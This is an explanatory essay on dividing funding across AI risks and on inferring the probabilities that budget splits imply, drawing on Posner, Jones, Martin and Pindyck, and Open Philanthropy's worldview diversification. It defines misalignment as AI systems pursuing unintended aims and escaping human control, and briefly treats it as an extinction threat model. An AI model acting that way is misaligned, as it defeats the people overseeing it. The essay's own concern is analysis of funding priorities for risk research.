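# Fixed, capped and bargained shares of effort across AI risks, and the probabilities they imply

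## The problem of dividing effort among AI risks

Governments, charities, universities and AI companies spend money and working hours on making artificial intelligence less dangerous. None can work on every danger at full strength, so each has to decide, openly or not, how to divide its effort. The standard advice from decision theory is to multiply how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, and to put effort where it reduces that product most. For AI, this tends to direct nearly everything to one risk, the extinction of humanity by machines that nobody controls, and many people who work on AI refuse to follow it. Some would fix the shares in advance, limit what a single risk may receive, or divide the budget through a bargain between rival views. But anyone who gives a possible extinction a small share seems to be assuming that it is very unlikely, and may not want to say how unlikely.

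### Kinds of risk and kinds of effort

Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and escape human control, which can happen even if nobody intends harm. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon, with the system doing what its user wants. Systemic harms are large, diffuse harms from ordinary AI use, such as concentrated power, lost jobs, surveillance and eroded trust.

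This division is a simplification. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also discuss accidents and arms races. They add that some defenses work against more than one risk. Hardening critical infrastructure, for example, protects it from both human attackers and misaligned systems. Such work is hard to place in a budget with one line per risk.

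Effort means any scarce resource that could go to one risk instead of another, such as money, staff, computing power for experiments or political attention. These resources do not convert freely into one another. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observe in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics have limited time and attention. A legislature that spends its session on extinction has less time for labor law, however large the research budget is.

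The two sides disagree about how effort is divided now. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for the questions that matter if AI is an ordinary technology. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls that description false in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It estimates that papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at the major AI conferences by at least ten to one. That figure comes from one party to the argument and depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Political attention is harder to measure, though Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after international meetings in the two previous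 years had focused on AI safety.

### What expected value recommends

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell gives the example of a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, which has an expected value of $50.

A hypothetical fund has $100 million a year to spend on AI risks. All the numbers in this example are invented. Misalignment has a 1% probability and would kill 8 billion people. Mass-casualty misuse has a 2% probability and would kill 80 million. Systemic harms are certain and as bad as 4 million deaths. The fund spends 15% of its money on misalignment, 25% on misuse and 60% on systemic harms.

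| Risk | Loss | Probability | Expected loss (deaths) | Share that maximizes expected value | The fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 8 billion deaths | 1% | 80 million | 93% | 15% |
| Misuse | 80 million deaths | 2% | 1.6 million | 2% | 25% |
| Systemic harms | as bad as 4 million deaths | certain | 4 million | 5% | 60% |

Turning expected losses into shares requires one more assumption, about how spending reduces those losses. The example assumes that returns are logarithmic, so doubling the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of its expected loss whether spending rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $40 million to $80 million. A risk's responsiveness is the fraction of its expected loss that a given proportional increase in spending removes, and the example assumes that it is the same for all three risks. If *E* is a risk's expected loss, *x* is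 the money spent on it and *r* is its responsiveness, then spending *x* removes *r* × *E* × ln(*x*), plus a constant, so the next dollar removes *r* × *E* / *x*. If the next dollar removed more expected loss from one risk than from another, the fund could do better by moving a dollar to the first. The best split therefore makes *r* × *E* / *x* equal for all three risks, and since *r* is the same for each, each must receive money in proportion to its expected loss. Misalignment accounts for 80 million of the 85.6 million expected deaths, so its share is 93%.

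At the fund's split, the next dollar would reduce expected loss 80 times as much if it went to misalignment rather than systemic harms. This assumes logarithmic returns, which favor spreading money across risks. If every dollar did as much good as the one before it, the best split would give the whole $100 million to misalignment.

These shares depend on the invented numbers. If the probability of misalignment were a tenth as high, at 0.1%, misalignment would still get 59% of the money. Someone who thinks systemic harms are as bad as 40 million deaths, and keeps the other original numbers, would give them 33% and misalignment 66%. There is no standard rate for converting democratic backsliding into deaths, so reasonable people could differ by that much.

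### Why many people reject the answer

One complaint is that the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Richards and his co-authors argue that if extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it more important than every lesser harm, and debate stops. That is a fair objection to assuming infinite losses, but it does not apply to the example, in which the loss is 8 billion deaths and the 93% comes from ordinary multiplication.

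In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor grant that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, such as raising government spending on the problem by orders of magnitude. They accept multiplying the probability by the stakes, but they reject the 1% figure because they think nobody has adequate grounds for such a number.

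Suppose the $100 in GiveWell's coin example depends instead on whether a business goes public. The investor knows very little about the business, guesses 60%, and lowers the guess to 50% to be careful. The expected value is $50, as it was for the coin. The arithmetic is the same whether a probability rests on a well-understood process or somebody more or less made it up, and a trustee might reasonably hesitate to commit $93 million based on the second kind.

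Richards and his co-authors want society to give priority to the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which the world spends relatively little to prevent because the probability is low and other problems are more pressing. Spending little on an event because it is improbable is what an expected-value maximizer would do, so the example is an odd one for their purpose. Brookings likewise wants policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, partly because it judged that AI firms were not close to building systems that could threaten humanity. That judgment dates from July 2025 and is less plausible now.

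These critics would all spend something, but they dispute how large the share should be. Richards and his co-authors say that some research on low-probability extinction is worthwhile, Brookings wants work on misalignment to continue, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that governments should do nothing.

### The opposite ranking

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case for putting systemic harms first. Its authors use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, in that it is transformative but slow to spread through the economy, and that it is a tool people can and should keep under control. On this view, catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true level is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which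 astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements resolved the question. They say nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation would probably not remove the uncertainty.

Systemic harms do not require such a discovery, because they arise from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. The Industrial Revolution similarly brought harsh working conditions and inequality without any machine escaping human control. The Knight Institute essay concludes that if AI is normal technology, these risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones. Narayanan had taken a related position two years earlier with different co-authors. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology,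 not from the technology itself.

The conclusion depends heavily on its condition. The authors say they describe what they regard as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. In the invented example, the median outcome is a world with systemic harms and no catastrophe, since misalignment has only a 1% chance of happening and misuse a 2% chance. Somebody who planned for the median could rank systemic harms first while fully accepting the 1% chance of misalignment. An expected-value planner could also accept everything the essay says about a world of normal technology, but would then ask how likely it is that the world is not like that, a probability the essay does not estimate.

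Not all catastrophes rank at the bottom of the list. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan stressed that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology, which is a slow process. Their urgent priority there is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. This mostly means spending against misuse, on measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

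### The charge of a hidden number

The AI Futures Project has two objections to setting speculative risks aside. First, it doubts that the category is coherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor count that erosion among the risks worth worrying about. Second, it thinks the practice is dangerous even if the category is coherent. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. The group thinks people who reason this way are so uncertain about a danger that they "act as if" they were certain of safety.

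This goes too far as a description of Narayanan and Kapoor. The group itself concedes that they never explicitly recommend ignoring such risks and that it is interpreting them. A more careful version of the charge, which is harder to rebut, is that anyone who ranks a possible extinction low acts as if its probability were below some threshold, even if they never state one. In the example, someone who ranks systemic harms above misalignment by expected loss must think that 8 billion deaths multiplied by the probability of misalignment comes to less than 4 million, which requires a probability below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

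The implied probability depends on the assumptions. If systemic harms are as bad as 40 million deaths, it rises to one in 200. The accuser also assumes that risks should be ranked by expected loss, which the accused may not accept.

Some people do name a probability. The blog Slate Star Codex described readers who were so sure AI posed no risk that one in 10,000 seemed too high to them, and who wanted one in a million or less. The post described this as a symptom of overconfidence. It may have been, but because those readers named a probability, they could defend the share of effort it implies. At one in a million, expected-value arithmetic would give misalignment about $140,000 of the invented fund's $100 million. A person who gives misalignment a small share without naming any probability can't defend it that way, and the schemes below may or may not offer another way.

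### Three families of scheme

Fixed shares start from worldviews, which are bundles of contestable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that each favor one kind of spending. In worldview diversification, the funder picks several worldviews that seem plausible, gives each a part of the budget (its bucket), and spends each bucket by that worldview's own standard. In the invented fund, $60 million might go to a worldview focused mainly on present and well-documented harms, $25 million to one focused on terrorism and war, and $15 million to one based on the expectation that AI will become uncontrollable. Staff can rely on expected-value calculations as much as they like within the last bucket, but they have no claim on the other $85 million.

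Caps and floors can start from the expected-value allocation and limit it. A cap is the most that one risk may receive, and a floor is the least, regardless of the calculated share. A cap of $15 million on misalignment would free about $78 million for the other two risks. A floor under systemic harms would protect their funding if a new estimate made some catastrophe look more likely.

In a moral parliament, views hold seats in proportion to their credibility, and their delegates vote or bargain over what to do. The resulting shares of effort need not match the shares of seats. Delegates who care intensely about misalignment and hardly at all about other risks might concede most of the money in return for a research program they particularly want. The split depends on the bargaining rules and on what each party would get if the talks failed.

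### The question in three parts

All three could produce the 15/25/60 split, and the charge would apply however the fund arrived at it. Whether the charge succeeds depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

In Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky describes the appeal of the idea that, with enough effort, one might translate any decision into probabilities and values. For a budget, this is partly algebra. An outsider can assume how bad each loss is and how it responds to spending, then solve for the probability that would make the observed split the best one. This calculation is possible even if the fund chose its shares at random.

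The algebra cannot show whether the person who chose the shares held the implied probability or used it, because that depends on how they actually decided. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay about grantmaking for causes such as AI risk and biological risk, suggests that the answer is often somewhere in between, since very few people explicitly calculate the expected value of their grants, but a background sense of the probabilities informs what they do.

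Dividing effort by fixed, capped or bargained shares may not remove the need for a probability. Read the Sequences' *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* insists that the laws of probability are laws, but does not always advise people to make up a number and act on whatever follows from it. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way of deciding without probabilities. People propose courses of action, criticize them in rough proportion to the stakes, and choose the one that best survives criticism. But a funding scheme has to produce actual shares, so somebody must set the size of the buckets, the height of the cap or the number of seats. If they do this by judging one worldview more credible than another, that judgement may already include a judgement about how likely AI is to escape control.

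## How to calculate the probability a budget implies

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the probability of a disaster to work out how much to spend on preventing it. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge and law professor Richard Posner did the reverse. He was worried about disasters such as asteroid strikes and bioterrorism, which can have a "very low or unknown probability", as he wrote in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008). He divided what a government already spent on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the annual probability that would justify the spending. He called this inverse cost-benefit analysis.

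### Posner's calculation and its flaw

One of his examples is a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the deaths come to $700 trillion, and he raised the total to $1 quadrillion to cover other harms. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent such an attack. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought an attack was much more likely than that, so he concluded the government was spending too little. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, agrees that the probability is higher. His own guess is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, though he says nobody has a well-founded estimate.

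The implied probability depends on the value placed on a life, and Posner used two values. For a strike by a ten-kilometer asteroid, which would kill everybody, he used $50,000 a life, arguing that lives count for less when the probability of death is below one in a million. For a two-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million. He therefore valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, even after doubling the deaths to allow for people who would never be born, and the loss from the smaller disaster at $3 quadrillion. Parson finds none of Posner's arguments for the discount persuasive. At $2 million a life, the implied probability of the extinction strike would be 40 times lower, even if spending on asteroids stayed the same.

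A more basic problem is that dividing spending by loss treats the spending as if it removed the whole risk. If $2 billion a year bought complete protection against a loss of $1 quadrillion, it would be worth paying whenever the annual probability was above two in a million. But $2 billion buys only partial protection, and someone setting a budget needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. Parson makes this point by distinguishing total from marginal effects.

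Suppose a government spends *x* a year to reduce the annual probability *p* of a fixed loss *L*, and each 1% increase in spending reduces *p* by ε%. (Economists call ε an elasticity.) The government wants to minimize its spending plus the expected loss, *x* + *p* × *L*. Spending another 1% costs 0.01 × *x* and reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × ε × *p* × *L*. At the best level of spending these two amounts are equal, so *x* = ε × *p* × *L*, and the implied probability is *x* / (ε × *L*). Posner's formula leaves out ε, so it is right only when ε is 1.

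With an elasticity of 0.1, the $2 billion implies a probability of 1 in 50,000. With an elasticity of 0.02, it implies 1 in 10,000, which is inside Parson's range. So a government could agree with Parson about the danger and still defend its budget, if it expected little enough from more biodefense spending. If no available measure reduces the risk at all, the best amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster is. Parson is fairly tolerant of this, because Posner wanted only an order of magnitude and was comparing numbers that were far apart. That defense is reasonable for the two-kilometer asteroid, where the implied probability was about 1 in 800 million and the estimated one about 1 in 250,000. It is weaker for bioterrorism, where the gap could be as small as a factor of 50.

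Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk about the book, objects to the $2 billion instead. Posner counted direct biodefense research and monitoring, but intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary biotechnology also make an attack less likely or less deadly. It guesses that this combined spending implies a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. By Posner's formula, that would take between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, which is a high estimate. The objection is still sound in principle, and it applies to any funder who isn't the only one working on a risk.

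### A formula for a divided budget

Posner's government can change its total spending, but the invented fund must divide a fixed $100 million a year, so its shares can show only how the risks compare with one another. Dropping the first section's assumption that all three risks are equally responsive to spending makes the formula more general but not much harder.

Write *p* for a risk's probability, *L* for the loss if it happens, *k* for its responsiveness (the *r* of the earlier calculation) and *x* for the money it receives. With the same logarithmic returns as before, the next dollar removes *k* × *p* × *L* / *x*, and the best split makes this equal for every risk. Each risk's share *s* is therefore proportional to *p* × *L* × *k*. For any two risks *i* and *j*,

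*s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ = (*p*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ) / (*p*ⱼ × *L*ⱼ × *k*ⱼ).

To get the implied probability, rearrange this so that the probabilities are on the left:

*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ = (*s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ) × (*L*ⱼ × *k*ⱼ) / (*L*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ).

This gives a ratio of two probabilities, so one of them must be known from another source. In the example, systemic harms are certain, so their probability is 1 and the others can be calculated from it. The fund spends 15% of its money on misalignment, 25% on misuse and 60% on systemic harms. Responsiveness is the same for all three, so it cancels.

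For misalignment, the ratio of shares is 15/60, or 0.25, and the ratio of losses is 4 million to 8 billion, or 0.0005. Multiplying the two gives 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. For misuse, the ratio of shares is 25/60 and the ratio of losses is 4 million to 80 million, or 0.05, so the product is about 0.021, or about 2%.

The fund's stated probabilities were 1% for misalignment and 2% for misuse. Relative to its spending on systemic harms, its spending on misuse is therefore almost exactly what an expected-value maximizer would choose. Its spending on misalignment fits a probability of 1 in 8,000, which is 80 times lower than the one it states. But an outsider who calculates that probability from the budget has supplied several assumptions, so it would be premature to conclude that the fund takes misuse seriously but doesn't believe its own figure for misalignment.

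### How much each assumption matters

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Implied probability of misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 |
| Misalignment is ten times less responsive to spending | 1 in 800 |
| Systemic harms are ten times worse (40 million deaths) | 1 in 800 |
| The loss from misalignment is 1,000 times larger | 1 in 8 million |
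| The split is 30/25/45 | 1 in 3,000 |

Doubling the money for misalignment would be a large change for the people who work at the fund, but it raises the implied probability by a factor of less than three. Changing the assumed loss can move the probability by a factor of a thousand. Eight billion deaths is roughly the number of people alive, and someone who also counts the people who would have lived in later centuries could easily multiply the loss by 1,000. The same 15% share would then imply a probability of 1 in 8 million. A critic can therefore make the fund look absurdly complacent by picking a large enough loss.

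Changing the shares achieves much less in the other direction. Suppose the fund wants its budget to imply the 1% it states, and it keeps misuse's share at 25%. It would have to give misalignment 71% of the money and systemic harms less than 4%. Misuse would then get seven times as much as systemic harms, and the implied probability for misuse would rise to 35%. Moving money to correct one implied probability distorts another, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

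The disagreement about losses is just as wide in published work. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how high a probability of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that greatly speeds up economic growth. The planner decides whether to build the technology rather than how to divide a budget, but the results show how sensitive such thresholds are to the way one values outcomes. They depend heavily on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. If its value keeps rising without limit, as it does on a logarithmic scale, the acceptable probability ranges from about 5.5% to 91%, depending on growth and on how heavily the planner discounts the future. If its value levels off, the range is about 1 to 13 in a million. With 20% growth and a 1% discount rate, for example, the planner would accept a 59% chance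 of extinction in the logarithmic case and about 7 in a million in the other, even though the assumed effects of AI on the economy and humanity are the same in both.

Responsiveness usually gets too little attention. A fund might believe that misalignment has a 1% probability and would kill 8 billion people, but that money does very little to reduce the risk, perhaps because there are few good researchers to hire. If misalignment were 80 times less responsive to money than systemic harms, the 15/25/60 split would be right at a probability of 1%. Eighty is a large factor, but estimates of how much research reduces the risk of an unprecedented event are too imprecise to rule it out.

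### The probability below which a risk gets nothing

With logarithmic returns, the next dollar removes *k* × *p* × *L* / *x*, which grows without limit as spending, *x*, approaches zero. The first dollar is therefore always worth spending, and every risk with a probability above zero gets some money. Even at a probability of one in a million, misalignment gets the $140,000 a year worked out in the first section. In practice, that might not pay for one researcher, and a fund might sensibly prefer to spend it on something else.

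A small change to the formula removes the problem. Let spending *x* remove *k* × *p* × *L* × ln(1 + *x*/*a*), where *a* is an amount of money that sets how quickly the returns fall off. The next dollar now removes *k* × *p* × *L* / (*a* + *x*), and the first dollar removes *k* × *p* × *L* / *a*, which is a finite amount. Call λ the expected loss that the last dollar removes elsewhere in the budget. If the first dollar on a risk removes less than λ, an expected-value maximizer leaves that dollar where it is. The entry threshold *p*\* is the probability at which the two are equal:

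*p*\* = λ × *a* / (*k* × *L*).

Suppose the example has only two risks, and the fund spends its whole $100 million on systemic harms but is considering whether to start on misalignment. Systemic harms keep the original logarithmic returns, so the last dollar there removes *k* × 4 million / 100 million, or 0.04 × *k* deaths. Let *a* be $5 million for misalignment. Multiplying 0.04 by 5 million gives 200,000, and dividing by 8 billion gives an entry threshold of 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000.

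In this version, the best amount for misalignment rises gradually through that point. It is zero below a probability of 1 in 40,000, including at one in a million. It is about $4.5 million at 1 in 20,000, $16 million at 1 in 8,000, and $95 million at 1%.

Expected-value maximizers therefore also have a probability below which they set a catastrophic risk aside, though people who make the charge described in the first section sometimes write as if only their opponents had such a threshold. The difference is that a maximizer derives the threshold from other quantities and has to change it when they change. If misalignment would kill more people, the threshold falls. If the fund finds an excellent use for its money elsewhere, λ rises and so does the threshold. The maximizer doesn't have to decide that a one-in-40,000 chance of extinction is in itself too small to deserve attention.

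The amount *a* can also be read as money that others have already spent on the risk, because ln(1 + *x*/*a*) equals ln(*a* + *x*) − ln(*a*). If other donors have spent $50 million instead of $5 million, the threshold in the two-risk example rises to 1 in 4,000. A fund could then reasonably give misalignment nothing even if it put the probability at ten times the original threshold, because others have already paid for the best work.

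A zero in a budget is thus harder to interpret than a small share. A positive share implies a specific probability once the other inputs are settled. An outsider can conclude from a zero only that the probability is below the entry threshold, and only if the fund is maximizing expected value. Posner also considered the possibility that a particle accelerator might convert the Earth into a small sphere of "strange" matter, and he asserted that nobody was spending anything to prevent it. As Parson points out, Posner's formula then gives an implied probability of zero. Very few people, if any, believed that the probability was literally zero, and spending nothing doesn't commit anyone to that belief.

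The same formulas also give the probability at which a cap starts to bind, which depends on where the fund sets the cap.

### What a budget cannot reveal

A share fixes only the product of probability, loss and responsiveness. One director might think misalignment has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and is as responsive to spending as the other risks, while another thinks the probability is 1% and the responsiveness 80 times lower. They will choose the same budget every year, so their accounts won't show that they disagree by a factor of 80 about how likely AI is to kill everyone. To learn which of them runs the fund, somebody has to ask, or watch how the budget changes when a promising new research method makes misalignment more responsive. If the method makes it as responsive as the other risks, the second director should move a lot of money to it. The first has less reason to, having already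 thought it was that responsive.

Other funders also complicate the calculation, because what the next dollar achieves depends on total spending on a risk, not just the fund's part of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other donors spend $500 million a year on misalignment and nothing on the other two risks. Misalignment then receives $515 million in all, against $60 million for systemic harms, and the implied probability rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 230. A fund that believes other donors overspend on misalignment may give it a small share to compensate. Anyone who calculates an implied probability from that share alone will wrongly conclude that the fund thinks misalignment is unlikely.

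The formula also assumes that work on one risk doesn't change the value of work on another. Defenses that help against two risks break this assumption. If $10 million of the misuse money goes to hardening power grids, and the hardening works equally well against misaligned systems, then misalignment effectively receives $25 million and its implied probability rises to 1 in 4,800.

Catastrophes also interact economically, even when the defenses against them have nothing in common. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes can't decide about them one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a known future date unless averted, and each would cut consumption in half. If society faced only one, it would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at the later date, to avert it. If it also faced the second,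 the figure would rise to 40%, because people who expect to be poor value each remaining bit of consumption more. But society would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because the first sacrifice makes any further sacrifice more painful.

Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Society would give up 40% to avert either one alone, so each is worth averting on its own. But once society has paid to avert one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the cost. The best policy is therefore to avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which because the two are identical.

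Someone who infers probabilities from budgets would see society spending heavily to avert one catastrophe and nothing to avert the other, and might conclude that society thinks the neglected one is very unlikely, even though in the example it is certain. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) describes a larger illustration from the same research, with seven catastrophes. Each is worth averting in isolation, but the best policy averts only five, and the most damaging is one of the two it leaves alone. The inputs are rough guesses, so the illustration isn't advice about which disasters to ignore.

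This matters more for larger budgets. Martin and Pindyck say the usual method works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. Spending $100 million a year does not make a society noticeably poorer, so the invented fund can ignore this effect, but a government considering spending several percent of national income on AI risks would have to account for it.

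### Implied returns in finance

Investors use a similar method. Standard portfolio theory calculates how much of each asset to hold from the assets' expected returns, how risky they are and how they move together. But expected returns are hard to estimate, and small errors in them can produce extreme portfolios, so some investors work backwards. As Portfolio Optimizer's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Practice* explains, reverse optimization starts with a portfolio's weights and solves for the expected returns that would make it efficient, meaning that no other portfolio has a higher expected return for the same risk. The blog traces the idea to the economist William Sharpe and credits the Black–Litterman method, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs, with making it popular.

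Black and Litterman start with the portfolio that the market as a whole holds and calculate the returns it implies. Investors with no opinions about returns can accept the implied ones and hold the market portfolio. Investors who think, for example, that German bonds will do better than French ones adjust the implied returns in that direction, by a larger amount if they are more confident, and then calculate a new portfolio.

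The algebra is the same as for the fund, but the implied numbers are less reliable. A market portfolio reflects the decisions of many people with money at stake, which is some reason to start from its implied returns, whereas the 15/25/60 split may reflect a single meeting. Investors can also use past prices to estimate how assets move together, but there is no history of misalignment catastrophes from which to estimate the loss or the responsiveness. So the 1 in 8,000 is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, in the way that a market's implied return might be evidence about a bond.

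The fund can borrow from finance the habit of checking the implied numbers before settling on an allocation. Its directors can calculate that their split implies a probability of 1 in 8,000 and ask whether they believe it. If they don't, they may change the split, or they may find that they had made an unstated assumption about responsiveness or other donors. They can do this even if they didn't use a probability when they first chose the shares.

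### Benchmarks that start from a probability

It helps to compare these implied probabilities with what economists get when they run the calculation forwards. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. In his model, a typical person either consumes income or spends it on safety, and a single extinction risk comes due at the end of a period of about ten years. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

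*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × probability × value of life,

where the elasticity is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending. These are the same three ingredients as in the fund's formula, with responsiveness in the form of an elasticity and the loss in the form of a value of life.

Jones values a life at $10 million, which is roughly what American government agencies use and about 180 times a year's consumption per person. For a cautious first estimate, he assumes a probability of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income on the problem would be justified even if the spending were very ineffective. For his main estimate, he assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8%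 of GDP every year for the decade. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew them at random, with an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Each run assumes that the planner knows the risk and how well spending works. A real planner has to choose one level of spending without knowing either, and the best single choice can differ from that average. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones gave a more modest lower bound of 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that he could not give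 an exact figure.

The runs with zero spending show that Jones's model also has an entry threshold. Under his main assumptions, but with an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend is nothing. His approximation puts the threshold at about 0.33%, or 1 in 300, far higher than the fund's 1 in 40,000. It is higher because he assumes that safety spending must reach whole percentage points of GDP to achieve much, not because he is less worried about extinction. The first dollar therefore does very little for safety, and people would otherwise spend it on themselves.

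This makes a large difference to what a small budget implies. Suppose a country spends a hundred-thousandth of its GDP on preventing extinction by AI (roughly $310 million a year for the United States). The constant elasticity of 0.01 from Jones's first pass implies a probability of about 1 in 180,000, while the returns from his main estimate imply about 1 in 300, because under those returns any spending close to zero puts the country close to the threshold. Anyone who says that such a country "acts as if" extinction were a one-in-180,000 event is therefore making a strong assumption about how much the first few hundred million dollars can do.

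Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Jones cites, also argue that large spending can be justified without counting future generations. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the American government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the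 end, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

The 0.1 percentage point reduction is the most important of these inputs and the hardest to check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgment about the same product that the fund's share fixes: the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how much spending can reduce it. With their other figures unchanged, the package breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. A government that rejected it on cost-benefit grounds would have to expect a smaller reduction, either because it thought the catastrophes improbable or because it thought the measures wouldn't work.

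## Fixed shares for rival worldviews

The best-known example of fixed shares comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds work on AI risks, malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and scientific research. For about a decade, it has defended funding them all even when a calculation would favor one.

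### How the funder built its buckets

The policy goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organization and its former chief executive, compared a charity that protects people from malaria with campaigns to get hens out of cages. By his estimates, the charity saved a year of human life for about $100, and the campaigns gained the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar for someone who values those years equally, and none for someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters. The two causes are about equally good only if a hen's year has a very particular value relative to a human's, so anyone who acts on a single best guess will put all the money into one of them.

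Karnofsky proposed "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". He thought this made sense when the funder is very unsure which worldview is most reasonable and would get strongly diminishing returns from putting all the money behind one. He didn't recommend it to someone giving $100,000 a year, and he didn't say how a large funder should set the shares.

He went further in a 2018 update, published by Open Philanthropy, that named three main worldviews. Long-termists judge a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run future for civilization. Near-termists look at benefits over the next few decades, and are either human-centric, giving animals no weight, or animal-inclusive. The size of each worldview's bucket would depend partly on how much credence the funder gave it. Staff would compare grants only within a bucket, so they would not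 have to weigh a long-termist grant against malaria nets. They would fund the long-termist grant if it did more good, by long-termist criteria, than the last dollar in the long-termist bucket.

The update also gave tentative figures. Long-termist buckets would probably get at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant the charities that GiveWell recommends, and this share worked as a floor. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for around five years, mostly for practical reasons such as attracting good advisers and gaining experience. Staff would write down their preferred allocations and discuss their differences, but the donors would make the final decision.

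The funder's current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and an Animal-Inclusive worldview. Science is now a worldview in its own right. The statement gives no percentages, and the organization says it has no precise formula for balancing the four.

### Arguments an expected-value maximizer can accept

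Some of the funder's reasons for dividing its money are compatible with maximizing expected value. The most important is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much money to a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under one of them and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Dividing the budget evenly achieves 14 units. Giving it all to the best one achieves 10, because ten times the money only doubles the 5.

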